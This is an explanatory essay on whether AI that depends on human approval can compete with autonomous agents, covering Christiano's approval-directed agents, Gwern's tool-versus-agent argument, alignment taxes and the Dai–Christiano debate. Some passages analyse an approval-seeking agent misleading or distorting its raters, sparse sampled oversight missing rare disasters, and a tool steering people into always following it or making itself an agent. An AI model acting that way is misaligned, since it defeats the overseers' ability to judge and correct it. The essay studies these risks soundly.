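# Can AI that depends on human approval compete with autonomous agents?

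## Act-based agents, human approval and competitiveness

An act-based agent is an AI system that chooses each action according to what its user would want it to do next, and has no long-term goal of its own. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, described the idea in *Act based agents* as a way for people to stay in charge of machines somewhat more capable than themselves. The long-standing objection is that such systems will lose to AI that acts without consulting anyone, because people are slow and expensive and cannot see very far ahead. The essayist Gwern Branwen and the computer engineer Wei Dai made versions of this objection in 2016, and people who want AI to follow instructions have been answering it again since 2023.

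In a hypothetical example, two companies each use an AI assistant to clear a backlog of supplier invoices. The job has 200 steps, such as matching an invoice to an order or releasing a payment, and each step takes either assistant two seconds. One assistant must ask a manager before every step, and the manager takes five minutes on average to reply. It needs nearly seventeen hours to finish, while the other assistant, which never asks, needs about seven minutes. However, the slower company's manager would stop a payment to the wrong account. The dispute over competitiveness is about whether such protection is worth enough to keep the slower company in business. The difference in time depends heavily on what asking for approval has to involve.

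### Who decides and who acts

The AI systems in this dispute differ in how much they leave people to decide. An AI's overseer is the person or group whose judgment determines which of its actions are acceptable.

| Kind of system | What it does | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Computes and advises | People | People |
| Approval-directed agent | Takes the action its overseer would rate highest | The overseer, through real or predicted ratings | The AI |
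| Imitation learner | Takes the action its user would tell it to take | The user, as the AI predicts them | The AI |
| Narrow value learner | Takes the action its user would prefer, given the near-term preferences it has inferred | The AI, by the user's near-term preferences | The AI |
| Autonomous agent | Chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a person to approve each one | The AI | The AI |

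Christiano's label "act-based" covers approval-directed agents, imitation learners and narrow value learners. None of them has to be slow. A system is autonomous if it acts without waiting for a person, and an approval-directed agent can do this by predicting its overseer's ratings. The rivals that critics have in mind differ in choosing actions for their results, even when no overseer would have seen the merit of those actions.

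Act-based agents work from what the user wants in the short run, and Christiano uses a machine choosing a chess move to show how many things that could mean. From narrow to broad, the user may have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (they do not want to lose the bishop), the game (they want to win), what winning brings (respect for their research team) and their life as a whole (they want it to be fulfilling). Preferences about the steps of reasoning the machine uses to find its move are narrower still. Christiano concedes that he does not know which differences along this scale matter, or where on it mistakes become dangerous.

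The meaning of "act-based agent" has also changed. According to Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, the term once meant a simple AI that tries to do the kind of thing a person would do, but most people now use it to mean an AI that serves someone's short-term preferences on reflection. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's plan for training stronger systems in rounds, in which a person gets help from the AI of the previous round.) Preferences on reflection are roughly those a person would arrive at after long thought, perhaps with AI assistance. A chess player, for example, might choose a different move after a night of analysis than at first glance. The change matters to the objection because an AI that must follow its user's first impressions can play no better than those, while one that follows the user's considered judgment may play a good deal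 better, provided it can work out what that judgment would be.

### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an approval-directed design with a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each available action a, Arthur estimates E[r(a)], the expected rating Hugh would give the action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate.

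This rule does not require Arthur to look past Hugh's judgment to the results. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, and Hugh may be wrong. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the decisions can be no better than those of the less able of the two. This raises the question of why Hugh would not do the job himself.

Christiano answers that Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate an action without Hugh actually rating it, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once. The hypothetical Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than the real one could, with computers, assistants and hindsight to help him. He can also judge smaller steps. For example, he might rate a chess program's choices about which lines to explore rather than its final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second and the hypothetical Hugh thinks hard about each, the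 whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur can also advise Hugh on how to oversee better, or oversee a more powerful successor.

How Hugh assigns ratings matters as much as how well Arthur predicts them. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge, thinks there is a 1% chance it will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. On this scale, a fatal mistake and an unnecessary detour both get 0. Christiano would have Hugh rate crossing highly only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe, and make the penalty for a collapse much larger than the penalty for too much caution. An overseer who sets the penalties badly gets an agent that is either reckless or so cautious that competitors will overtake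 it.

### What the design buys and what it costs

The case for act-based design is that a rough model of the user is enough to avoid disaster. Even an AI with only the vaguest understanding of people can work out that killing its user is something the user would not approve of, do or want. Christiano describes the right interpretation of human preferences as surrounded by a massive crater of good-enough ones. An AI that starts anywhere in the crater will, for example, ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and these habits eventually lead it to the right interpretation. He argues that a goal-directed system has no comparable margin for error, because one with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to conceal the mistake. The equivalent failure in an approval-directed agent is more mundane. If Hugh, the overseer, is too apathetic to examine proposals properly, his agent Arthur works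 half-heartedly and somebody soon notices.

This seems right about gross errors but less convincing about subtle ones. An agent that searches for the highest-rated action may find one that earns its rating by misleading the rater. Christiano acknowledges in *Abstract approval-direction* that when such a system shows its proposals to a person, it may have optimized them so hard that merely looking at them distorts the person's judgment. Some safety researchers consider this reason enough to reject the approach. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) also worries that training on approval directly rewards a model for fooling the human who rates it.

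Christiano acknowledges the main drawback, which is that all these designs "only have as much foresight as the user", though he adds that in a sense this is why they are robust. The AI does not take an action if people cannot understand how it helps them, and this rules out brilliant plans as well as mad ones. For the AI to behave wisely, its users must be roughly its intellectual peers. Christiano thinks this is less demanding than it sounds, because users can draw on every technology they have, including other act-based agents, and can delegate the judging to people they trust. They also need only come fairly close to the AI's ability. It seems fine to him if a person takes a few days over a decision that the AI can make in a few seconds.

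The three-day allowance is about fifty thousand times as long as a five-second decision, and no firm could let its software wait that long every time. The allowance makes sense only if the software can act without waiting for the human to deliberate.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think, rather than find out where the diamond is. If people can judge this as well as the AI can, then an AI that predicts their verdict will do as well as one that predicts where the diamond is. Christiano considers it a big open question whether people can. In practice, the deliberation would consist of something like a week of work by people and existing AI systems, which may not leave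 them well enough informed.

He writes that human involvement is not meant as a very long-term solution. It has to last, at most, until all contemporary thinking about AI is obsolete, by which he means until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was when he wrote. Act-based systems therefore have to stay competitive only for that period. His proposal would fail if they were sure to lose in the first few years, but not if they were sure to lose only in the very long run.

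### Three arrangements under one phrase

"Human in the loop" normally means that a person must approve or choose an action before the system takes it, but people also use the phrase loosely for arrangements with very different costs.

With per-action approval, a person approves each step before the AI takes it, as the manager does with the invoices. With per-task instruction, a person sets a task, the AI chooses the steps, and the person checks the work at a few points or only at the end. If the manager handed over the whole backlog and then spent half an hour reviewing the results, the job would take under forty minutes. With training-time oversight, people use their judgment to train the system, which need not consult anyone when it acts.

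Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a scheme very close to training-time oversight. Each time the system needs human feedback, it consults a person with a small probability of, say, 0.001%. Whether or not it does, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. The person's real answer can arrive long after the decision, because it is used to keep the predictions accurate.

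Under this rule, the invoice assistant is still an approval-directed agent that ranks actions by what one particular manager would approve of. When the manager has to approve each action, the assistant needs nearly seventeen hours to clear the backlog. With the coin, it asks the manager a real question once in 100,000 steps on average, or once in 500 backlogs of this size, and it doesn't hold up any payment for the answer. It finishes in about seven minutes, plus the time the predictions take. The manager can spend an afternoon on each question instead of five minutes.

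Engineers who train a system on labeled examples often keep labeling a small share of its decisions after deployment, and *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents the coin flip as a stricter version of that practice. Because the system cannot tell in advance which decisions someone will rate, good behavior on the rated ones has to carry over to the rest. This guarantee is statistical, and it covers ordinary behavior better than rare disasters. Suppose the assistant makes a disastrous mistake once in a million steps. At a sampling rate of 0.001%, a rater would see the mistake about once in a hundred billion steps, by which time it would have happened about a hundred thousand times.

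Christiano would reply that a capable predictor does not need to see the mistake rated to predict disapproval. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan to drop them. He accepts that an AI with a weak understanding of people will make errors that a real overseer would have caught. Where the stakes are high, he would have the AI, Arthur, sometimes consult its human overseer, Hugh, even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Such an agent's speed then depends on how much of its work is high-stakes.

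Human oversight also adds work during training. Christiano explains in *Efficient feedback* that ratings of one system's decisions often cannot be used to train another, because different algorithms produce different outputs and end up in different situations. A developer may have to collect many new ratings for each new model, or even several times while training a single one.

### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

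Competitiveness is how close a safer design comes to the best unsafe one in cost, speed and quality of results. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano requires an alignment method to be competitive as well as secure and scalable. Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Per-action approval adds little to the cost of training, but it adds work and delay to every action for as long as the system runs. Training-time oversight gives the developer more work but leaves the running system nearly as fast as an unsupervised one.

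The burden in use depends on the kind of work. Microscope AI is the closest of Hubinger's eleven proposals to a tool AI. Developers train a predictive model, inspect its internals to learn what it has found in the data, and use that knowledge to guide human decisions. Hubinger thinks a human in the loop would be a fairly small burden for work that needs a few high-quality decisions, such as running a company or doing AI research. Human decision-makers might even command a market premium, since they may find it easier to negotiate with other people. He expects microscope AI to be no help with low-level decisions too numerous to hire people for, and the invoices fall into that category.

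*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date, meaning how soon developers can build a system compared with their competitors. Which of these matters depends on the contest. If the first AI past some threshold improves so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage, a project with a system twice as capable at half the price still loses by finishing 100 days late. If billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, the date hardly matters, and small differences in cost and performance have time to affect the outcome. Per-action approval adds to the cost of every step, so it would do the most damage in the slow contest, while months spent collecting ratings would do the most damage in the fast one.

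An alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of using the safer design. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, divides it into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. He measures the performance tax by the additional computation the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can switch suppliers easily.

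Leike's figures for training on human feedback are much milder than that threshold might suggest. He roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost does not grow with the size of the model. The process took about nine months for GPT-3 and had come down to about three by the time he wrote. For most uses the performance tax was negative. On average, human evaluators significantly preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results come from short pieces of text produced by an early generation of models, so they are weak evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps. They do show that training on human approval can make a product more attractive to buyers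 without anyone having to approve each answer. Leike did not expect the same techniques to keep working for more capable models. He wrote that once models take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, the raters will need AI assistance, and the infrastructure for doing that well was still under development.

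## The argument that tool AIs lose to agent AIs

The best-known argument that AI under human control cannot compete is about tool AI, which only advises. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI as the safer way to build very capable systems. He was explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend that donors support the institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He complained, among other things, that the institute had ignored the possibility that a powerful AI might only give advice, as Google Maps does.

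Google Maps scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's view, a tool and an agent differ by a single line of instructions. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given their data. A tool then explains that action and its likely effects to the user, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, so he expected that they could also run a very capable AI as a tool.

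Some critics had told Karnofsky that a tool would have to collect data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that it could work from the data it had and explain what other data it needed and why. He added that people could gradually let it skip particular steps of review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. But a company that keeps doing this will gradually turn its tool into an agent. Other critics had told him that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that security measures were the way to stop them. That may be a fair criticism of the institute, but it leaves open whether people who use tools can keep up with people who use agents.

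Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year. The 2023 retrospective *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* lists among his main points that tool AI is not trivial to build and is not obviously how people should or will develop advanced AI. "Explain the plan to the user" is easy to say in English but hard to write as a program. A program that picks explanations by how accurate they make the user's beliefs is already choosing its words for their effect on a person. The user also often cannot check the advice. A chess computer, for example, may recommend a pawn move based on a search through billions of lines of play.

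Yudkowsky also thought Karnofsky misunderstood ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the few programs that prompt them for decisions because those are the ones they deal with. He thought that in most cases, getting human advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

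### Gwern's economic argument

Gwern developed this last point into a full argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He claims that agents are worth more to their owners than tools because they act, and that they also learn and reason better, so even someone who only wanted advice would get better advice from an agent. Both claims appear in the original 2016 essay. Gwern's later additions include an account of YouTube's recommendations from 2019, Pentagon papers from the same year, and remarks on the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4.

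The economic argument starts from the premise that people want results, and that advice is a poor substitute. Drivers who use Google Maps, for example, would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. Gwern adds that a person in the loop limits how fast the whole process can run, and that this limit matters more as the AI improves. He also thinks the person will improve the results less and less, and eventually do more harm than good. He concludes that owners will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. He allows that regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing at once, may slow or even stop the shift to agents, "but the pressure will always be there."

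The claim about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a person accounts for a share h of it. The AI's share is 1 − h. If the AI becomes s times faster, its share shrinks to (1 − h)/s while the person's stays the same, so the job now takes h + (1 − h)/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

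As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/h. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now. (He also says that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The formula gives 11%.)

The overseer's share of the total time, h, can be far more than half. If a person takes a quarter of a second to react and the program takes a quarter of a millisecond, h is about 0.999, and an infinitely fast program would speed up the whole process by only 0.1%.

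The same thing happens in slower work. Suppose a task consists of 100 actions that take an AI six seconds each, and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one. The actions take ten minutes and the approvals take fifty.

| Speed of the AI | Time without approval | Time with approval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 |
| 10 times faster | 1 minute | 51 minutes | 51 |
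| 100 times faster | 6 seconds | 50 minutes 6 seconds | 501 |

Here h is 5/6, so the supervised task can never go more than 1.2 times as fast as it does now. In every row, the supervised company takes about fifty minutes longer per task than its rival, but the ratio between their times keeps growing. Whether the delay or the ratio matters depends on the business. A customer who needs a report by tomorrow will not notice a fifty-minute delay, but a trader will miss the trade.

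Amdahl's law describes the time for a single job, but a company with many separate jobs can make up for approval delays by hiring more reviewers. With the faster AI, an unsupervised system finishes 480 of these tasks in an eight-hour day. The supervised company can match that output by running many copies of the AI at once, but it needs fifty full-time reviewers. It can also ask for fewer approvals. If only five of the 100 actions are risky enough to need approval, the task takes three and a half minutes instead of 51.

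Whether human review is worth paying for depends on how much the mistakes cost. At $60 an hour, fifty minutes of review costs $50. If the unsupervised AI has a 1% chance of making a $10,000 mistake, its expected loss is $100 per task, and a reviewer who catches more than half of the mistakes saves more than the review costs. If the AI improves until the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $10, and even a perfect reviewer costs more than they save. Review becomes worthwhile again if the company then trusts the AI with million-dollar decisions. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest for frequent, fast work in which mistakes cost little.

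### Chess, drones and cockpits

Gwern's best historical example of human checks losing value is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. By his account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to the computer but won games by choosing well among its suggestions. Around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, began to decide more games. People now mostly prepare openings for the computer to use.

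Chess shows how a human check can become worthless even when the human is an expert, but not how soon the same will happen in other fields. Chess has fixed rules, undisputed results and practice games that take almost no resources, so developers could build programs with better judgment than any person and prove that it was better. Developers of an assistant that negotiates with suppliers have none of these advantages.

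Military drones are a less clear example. Gwern writes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and that operational pressure was slowly reducing human control to a formality. He later added that by 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterward. However, a pilot shortage is mainly a reason to automate the flying, which takes hours, rather than the decision to fire. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons also never required a person to approve each strike. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so official policy was already closer to allowing autonomous weapons than Gwern suggests.

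He claims that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airliner accidents, and that it is unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer on balance. Accident figures cannot show whether pilots help, because they include the flights on which a pilot made a fatal mistake but leave out those on which a pilot dealt with a fault and landed normally. Finding out would require comparing flights with and without pilots, and airlines do not fly passengers without pilots.

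Gwern also mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned in August 2012. He finds the episode unsurprising, since no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop. Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes and soon had to merge with a rival, so competition can evidently also eliminate a firm that checks too little. But traders did not respond by approving every order by hand. Automatic limits on what a program may buy or sell can stop such a disaster without slowing ordinary trades, which gives firms another alternative to human approval.

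### Why choosing helps a learner

Gwern's more original claim is that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. A learning system does better if it can choose what to learn from, how long to think and what to try next, and he counts these choices as actions.

Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a compound breaks down. If she tests temperatures at random, she needs about 1,000 tests to find it to within a degree. If she starts at 500 degrees and halves the remaining range with each test, she needs ten. Gwern cites the general form of this result for a toy problem, in which a learner that takes examples as they come needs a number proportional to 1/ε to reach an error of ε, while one that chooses its examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). The reduction is rarely this large in real problems, but choosing examples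 still helps with messier data, since a program that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn little from another photo of a dog.

A system can also choose how to spend its computation. Attention mechanisms let a neural network concentrate on the parts of an input that matter most, such as the ambiguous region of an image. With adaptive computation, the network chooses how many steps to spend on a problem. The designer adds a small penalty for each step, so the network learns to stop once its answer is good enough. Gwern extends the idea to training, where one program can choose another's learning rate or design its architecture.

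A system can hardly learn some things without trying them. If engineers recorded a robot arm making random movements, the recording would probably not contain a single successful grip, because gripping takes a long sequence of precise movements. An arm that can test its best attempt so far and improve on it will eventually learn to grip. Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind. It began by learning to predict the moves in human games, and he attributes its rise from professional to superhuman strength to the games it later played against itself. A program that has only studied human games may also play badly in positions that no sensible human would reach.

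Gwern concedes that all this makes systems harder to build and can require much more computation for training. He calls reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But he thinks it wins in the end because its best achievable performance is higher and the gap probably widens on harder tasks.

The argument counts too many things as "action". A network that looks twice at the blurry part of a photo changes nothing in the outside world, and Karnofsky's tool could do the same. The leading language models all use attention, and they learn it mainly by predicting text. Human approval need not be a serious obstacle to choosing data, either. The chemist could approve ten tests suggested by an AI in five minutes, which hardly matters if each test takes a day. AlphaGo made far too many moves in training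 for anyone to approve, but it made them inside a computer, and a person only had to approve the training run. The argument is strong where a system must act in the world often and quickly to learn.

Gwern later added YouTube as an example. In a 2019 talk, the lead author described how the company had started using reinforcement learning to account for the downstream effects of its recommendations, whereas earlier models had only predicted what a viewer would watch next. She called it the largest single launch improvement in two years and said that the system could "lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still chose every video themselves, so having a person make each choice offers little protection against a system that tries to influence their later choices.

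Gwern uses the same point against Google Maps, Karnofsky's favorite example. The service only offers advice, but so many drivers follow it that it changes the traffic, and Google collects data on the result. Google presumably also tests variations of the service to increase its use. Gwern calls Google Maps a "secret agent", although he admits it is hard to say how far to push the comparison.

### The superset proof

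Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by doing nothing except communicate. Let a policy π be a rule for what a system does in each situation, and let V(π) be the value of the results. Every policy available to a tool is also available to an agent, and the best member of a larger set cannot be worse than the best member of a smaller one:

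max V(π) over agent policies ≥ max V(π) over tool policies

He states two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn where acting does not help, and its time horizon must be long enough for the gains from what it learns to outweigh the losses from exploring.

These conditions can easily fail. Suppose an AI's advice is worth $10 per job. If the AI acts by itself, it earns $12 on most jobs, but one job in fifty goes wrong and costs $150. Acting then earns an average of $8.76 per job, so the best policy is to only give advice. An agent that has to discover this over just twenty jobs has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures and never learning to stop. Over a million jobs, the losses from learning this would be small compared with total earnings. But if a failure kills someone or bankrupts the owner, no number of later jobs will make up for it.

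Even when the conditions hold, the proof allows for a tie, as Gwern points out. An accountant who is willing to commit fraud also has more options than an honest one, and honest accountants still find work. Success in a market depends on how large the agent's advantage is and who pays for the errors, and the proof covers neither.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might bring about its own change into an agent. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. The tool is the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan for almost any goal will be some version of "turn me into an agent with that goal." The plan might do this less explicitly, by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

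One reader of *Tools want to become agents* objected that an AI told to complete a finite task and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not restrict what the plan contains. He called the argument fairly weak and said the real question was how far his toy example applied to real systems. A simpler route to the same result requires no scheming by the AI. Another reader observed that people who automate a process naturally move from a program that answers questions to one that acts, because they get tired of carrying out advice that is always right.

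### Services and specialization

The fullest case that narrow tools would win anyway is *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each turning inputs into outputs in one domain. Several services might help with different parts of AI research, but human researchers would still apply the results and build the next system. He thought the whole process could be automated, but that this would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. He still assumed that someone would eventually build a self-improving agent, and thought that superintelligent services could help protect the world from it.

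His argument changes the comparison in Gwern's proof, which is between one agent and one tool. A buyer may instead be comparing a general agent with a large catalog of specialized products, and a specialized product may be cheaper and easier to test. But someone or something has to connect the services. If people do it, they become the slow step that Amdahl's law describes, and if software does it, the combined system acts without them. Gwern also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who objects that the range of useful tasks is too large for special-purpose software, and that some of the tasks would change before anyone had finished writing it.

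Events have gone against Drexler on this point. Companies built general models and then worked on turning them into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists some of their announcements from that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and in July two OpenAI researchers boasted that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself. Announcements are partly marketing, and Yudkowsky had argued one side of this debate since 2012. But automating AI research is plainly not the odd project Drexler expected it to be. The 2023 look back at Karnofsky's proposal had already judged that Gwern's prediction seemed to be winning out, though it credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI.

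Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that tools and agents specialize in different things, and that most of the intelligence comes from the tool. In 2023, he described a chatbot like GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter attached. The forklift is a model that has learned to predict the next piece of text in a fixed body of data, and he put its share of the computation spent on training at 99.9%. A model that takes trillions of training steps cannot stop after each one to act and wait for a reward. A stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would get nearly all of its ability from this kind of text prediction, which involves no actions. Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them. He does not claim that humans must always be in the loop, or that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits.

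Barak is right that Gwern underestimated prediction. Gwern's essay gives the impression that a system must choose its own data to become very capable, yet GPT-4 became capable largely by predicting text that people had already written. But this doesn't make tools much more competitive, because if the adapter takes few resources to build, almost anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent. Critics told Barak this at the time, citing AutoGPT, a program that had language models pursue goals by repeatedly prompting themselves.

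### What reasoning models changed

Since OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Typically, the model writes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, an automatic checker tests the answers, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. The model learns which approaches to try, when to check its work and when to stop. Gwern had classed these choices about computation as actions. He was right that learning to make them by trial and reward would improve models' answers, and the improvement has been large.

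The method also starts with a model that has already learned from prediction, as Barak's picture would suggest, but his 99.9% figure is out of date. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said that turning its base model into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, or around 5% of the roughly $6 million cost of the base model. In July 2025, xAI said that it had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the prediction stage. Companies' own figures are hard to compare, but they show that reinforcement learning is no longer always a small part of training.

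Gwern's essay conflates training a model as an agent with deploying it as one. A reasoning model that learned to solve equations by reinforcement was an agent in his sense throughout its training, but its owner can still use it as a tool that only answers questions. The benefits of reinforcement learning are therefore not an argument against requiring human approval in deployment. The pressure to give such models email accounts and payment systems is economic, because a model that can plan a hundred steps is worth much more to a business if it can also carry them out.

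### Which premises reach act-based agents

Unlike tools, act-based agents carry out actions themselves, so some of the arguments against tools don't apply to them. How well the rest apply depends on whether the agent waits for its overseer to respond or predicts what the overseer would say.

| Premise | Tool AI | Act-based agent that waits for approval | Act-based agent that predicts approval |
|---|---|---|---|
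| Owners want results, not advice | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A person in the loop limits speed | Applies | Applies | Hardly applies |
| Human judgment falls behind the AI's | Applies | Applies | Applies if the predictions copy that judgment |
| Choosing data and computation improves learning | Applies where learning requires action in the world | Applies where choices are too many to approve | Does not apply if the overseer would approve the choices |
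| More options cannot make the best result worse | Applies | Applies to actions the overseer would reject | Applies to actions the overseer would reject |

Paul Christiano's scheme of consulting a person about 0.001% of decisions would take an average of 0.03 seconds of the person's time in the 100-action task, so the objection from Amdahl's law barely applies to it.

The premise about human judgment is harder to avoid. In a later footnote on the training of GPT-3 and GPT-4, Gwern writes that OpenAI found it very difficult to get good human ratings, because raters easily fell for text that was fluent but wrong or that took extensive research to check. An agent that accurately predicts such ratings can act quickly, but it will still make the raters' mistakes. Christiano proposes having it predict their considered judgment instead, but it is unclear whether anyone can train it to do that. Experiments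 could partly settle whether training on approval produces weaker agents than training on results.

The superset proof also carries over, in a narrower form. An autonomous agent can take any action an overseer would approve, and others. Its advantage is at most the difference in value between the best plan overall and the best plan the overseer would accept. In chess this advantage can be zero, because a sensible player who has seen a strong program win thousands of games will approve whatever move it recommends. An overseer has no such record for a ten-year company plan, so a competitor's autonomous agent could gain a great deal by pursuing a good plan that no overseer would have understood.

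## Wei Dai's objection to act-based agents and Paul Christiano's reply

Gwern was writing about AI that only gives advice. In the same year, Wei Dai made a similar objection to act-based agents, and Paul Christiano replied. They argued in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Some of the comments were under a post about AlphaGo's match with the Go champion Lee Sedol. The others were under *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky's 2013 essay about how much evidence it should take to believe a very improbable claim with enormous stakes.

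Dai imagined a future in which many owners of very capable AI compete for resources. He thought an act-based agent, which is never fully autonomous because it depends on people, would probably have a significant weakness in at least one crucial area of this competition. Such an agent could match its rivals at almost everything and still lose. For example, a company's AI might design products as well as any other but need an hour of human attention during a cyberattack that is over in ten minutes. In ordinary business, a firm that is slow at one thing can usually make up for it elsewhere or pay someone else to do it. Dai's claim is strongest for contests like the cyberattack, where a single loss can be fatal.

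He had a similar worry about the institute that Karnofsky criticized, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had fewer resources than its rivals and would have to choose a design it could reliably make safe, while they could choose mainly for capability. He had therefore opposed it doing any AI research.

### Why owners might give up the safer design

Christiano thought an AI only had to want to defer to people's views on hard philosophical questions, and to understand roughly how people would like it to handle the uncertainty in the meantime. It did not have to settle the questions by itself. Dai asked what would happen if this deference worked but used a lot of resources. Suppose an owner's AI gives an apparently persuasive argument for switching to a system that simply maximizes a fixed formula, and the owner believes the formula covers most or all of what they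 value. Dai doubted that many people would resist. The few who did would be at a disadvantage in the competition for resources, because they would still be spending resources on deference when everyone else had stopped.

A well-functioning act-based agent shouldn't make this suggestion if its owner would reject it after thinking it through. But a company selling the simpler system could make the same suggestion in an advertisement, so Dai's argument doesn't require the act-based agent to malfunction.

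Dai also asked how many people could train an AI to defer to them properly. Christiano expected a working scheme to be usable by about as many people as can learn to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. However, he thought hardly anyone would actually do the overseeing. His comparison was with M, an assistant that Facebook was then testing, in which human trainers got the software to do what they wanted and users trusted the trainers. (Facebook closed M in January 2018, when it still relied on people for much of its work, so it is not an encouraging precedent on cost.)

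Dai replied that this would leave most users at the mercy of people with far more powerful AI. As one of those users, he would worry about unfair trades, theft of his property, or being left behind. He would be very tempted by another design that claimed to serve him directly, even if it was less safe. Christiano answered that people in industrial societies already depend on cars, programs and investments they don't understand. He added that a buyer of the rival design would depend just as much on its developer, whether or not the developer also employed people to help run it.

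Christiano seems right that the rival design would not give its buyer more control. But Dai's concern was about what buyers would choose, and they can prefer a product for a benefit they wrongly believe it has.

### Copying people and being judged by them

Christiano didn't claim much confidence in act-based designs. He was working on them because they seemed the most natural to explore at the time, and because a problem they could cleanly avoid was less likely to be a fundamental obstacle. He could see why an imitation learner, which does what its user would tell it to do, would be at a disadvantage by default, but not why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage against an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

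Recognizing good work is often easier than producing it. If a programmer writes a brilliant solution to a certain kind of problem in 0.5% of her attempts, so does a perfect imitation of her. An approval-directed agent can draft 1,000 solutions to such a problem, predict how she would rate each one after testing it, and give her the best. The chance that at least one is brilliant is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. She only has to distinguish a brilliant solution from one that merely looks good, and running the program helps her do that.

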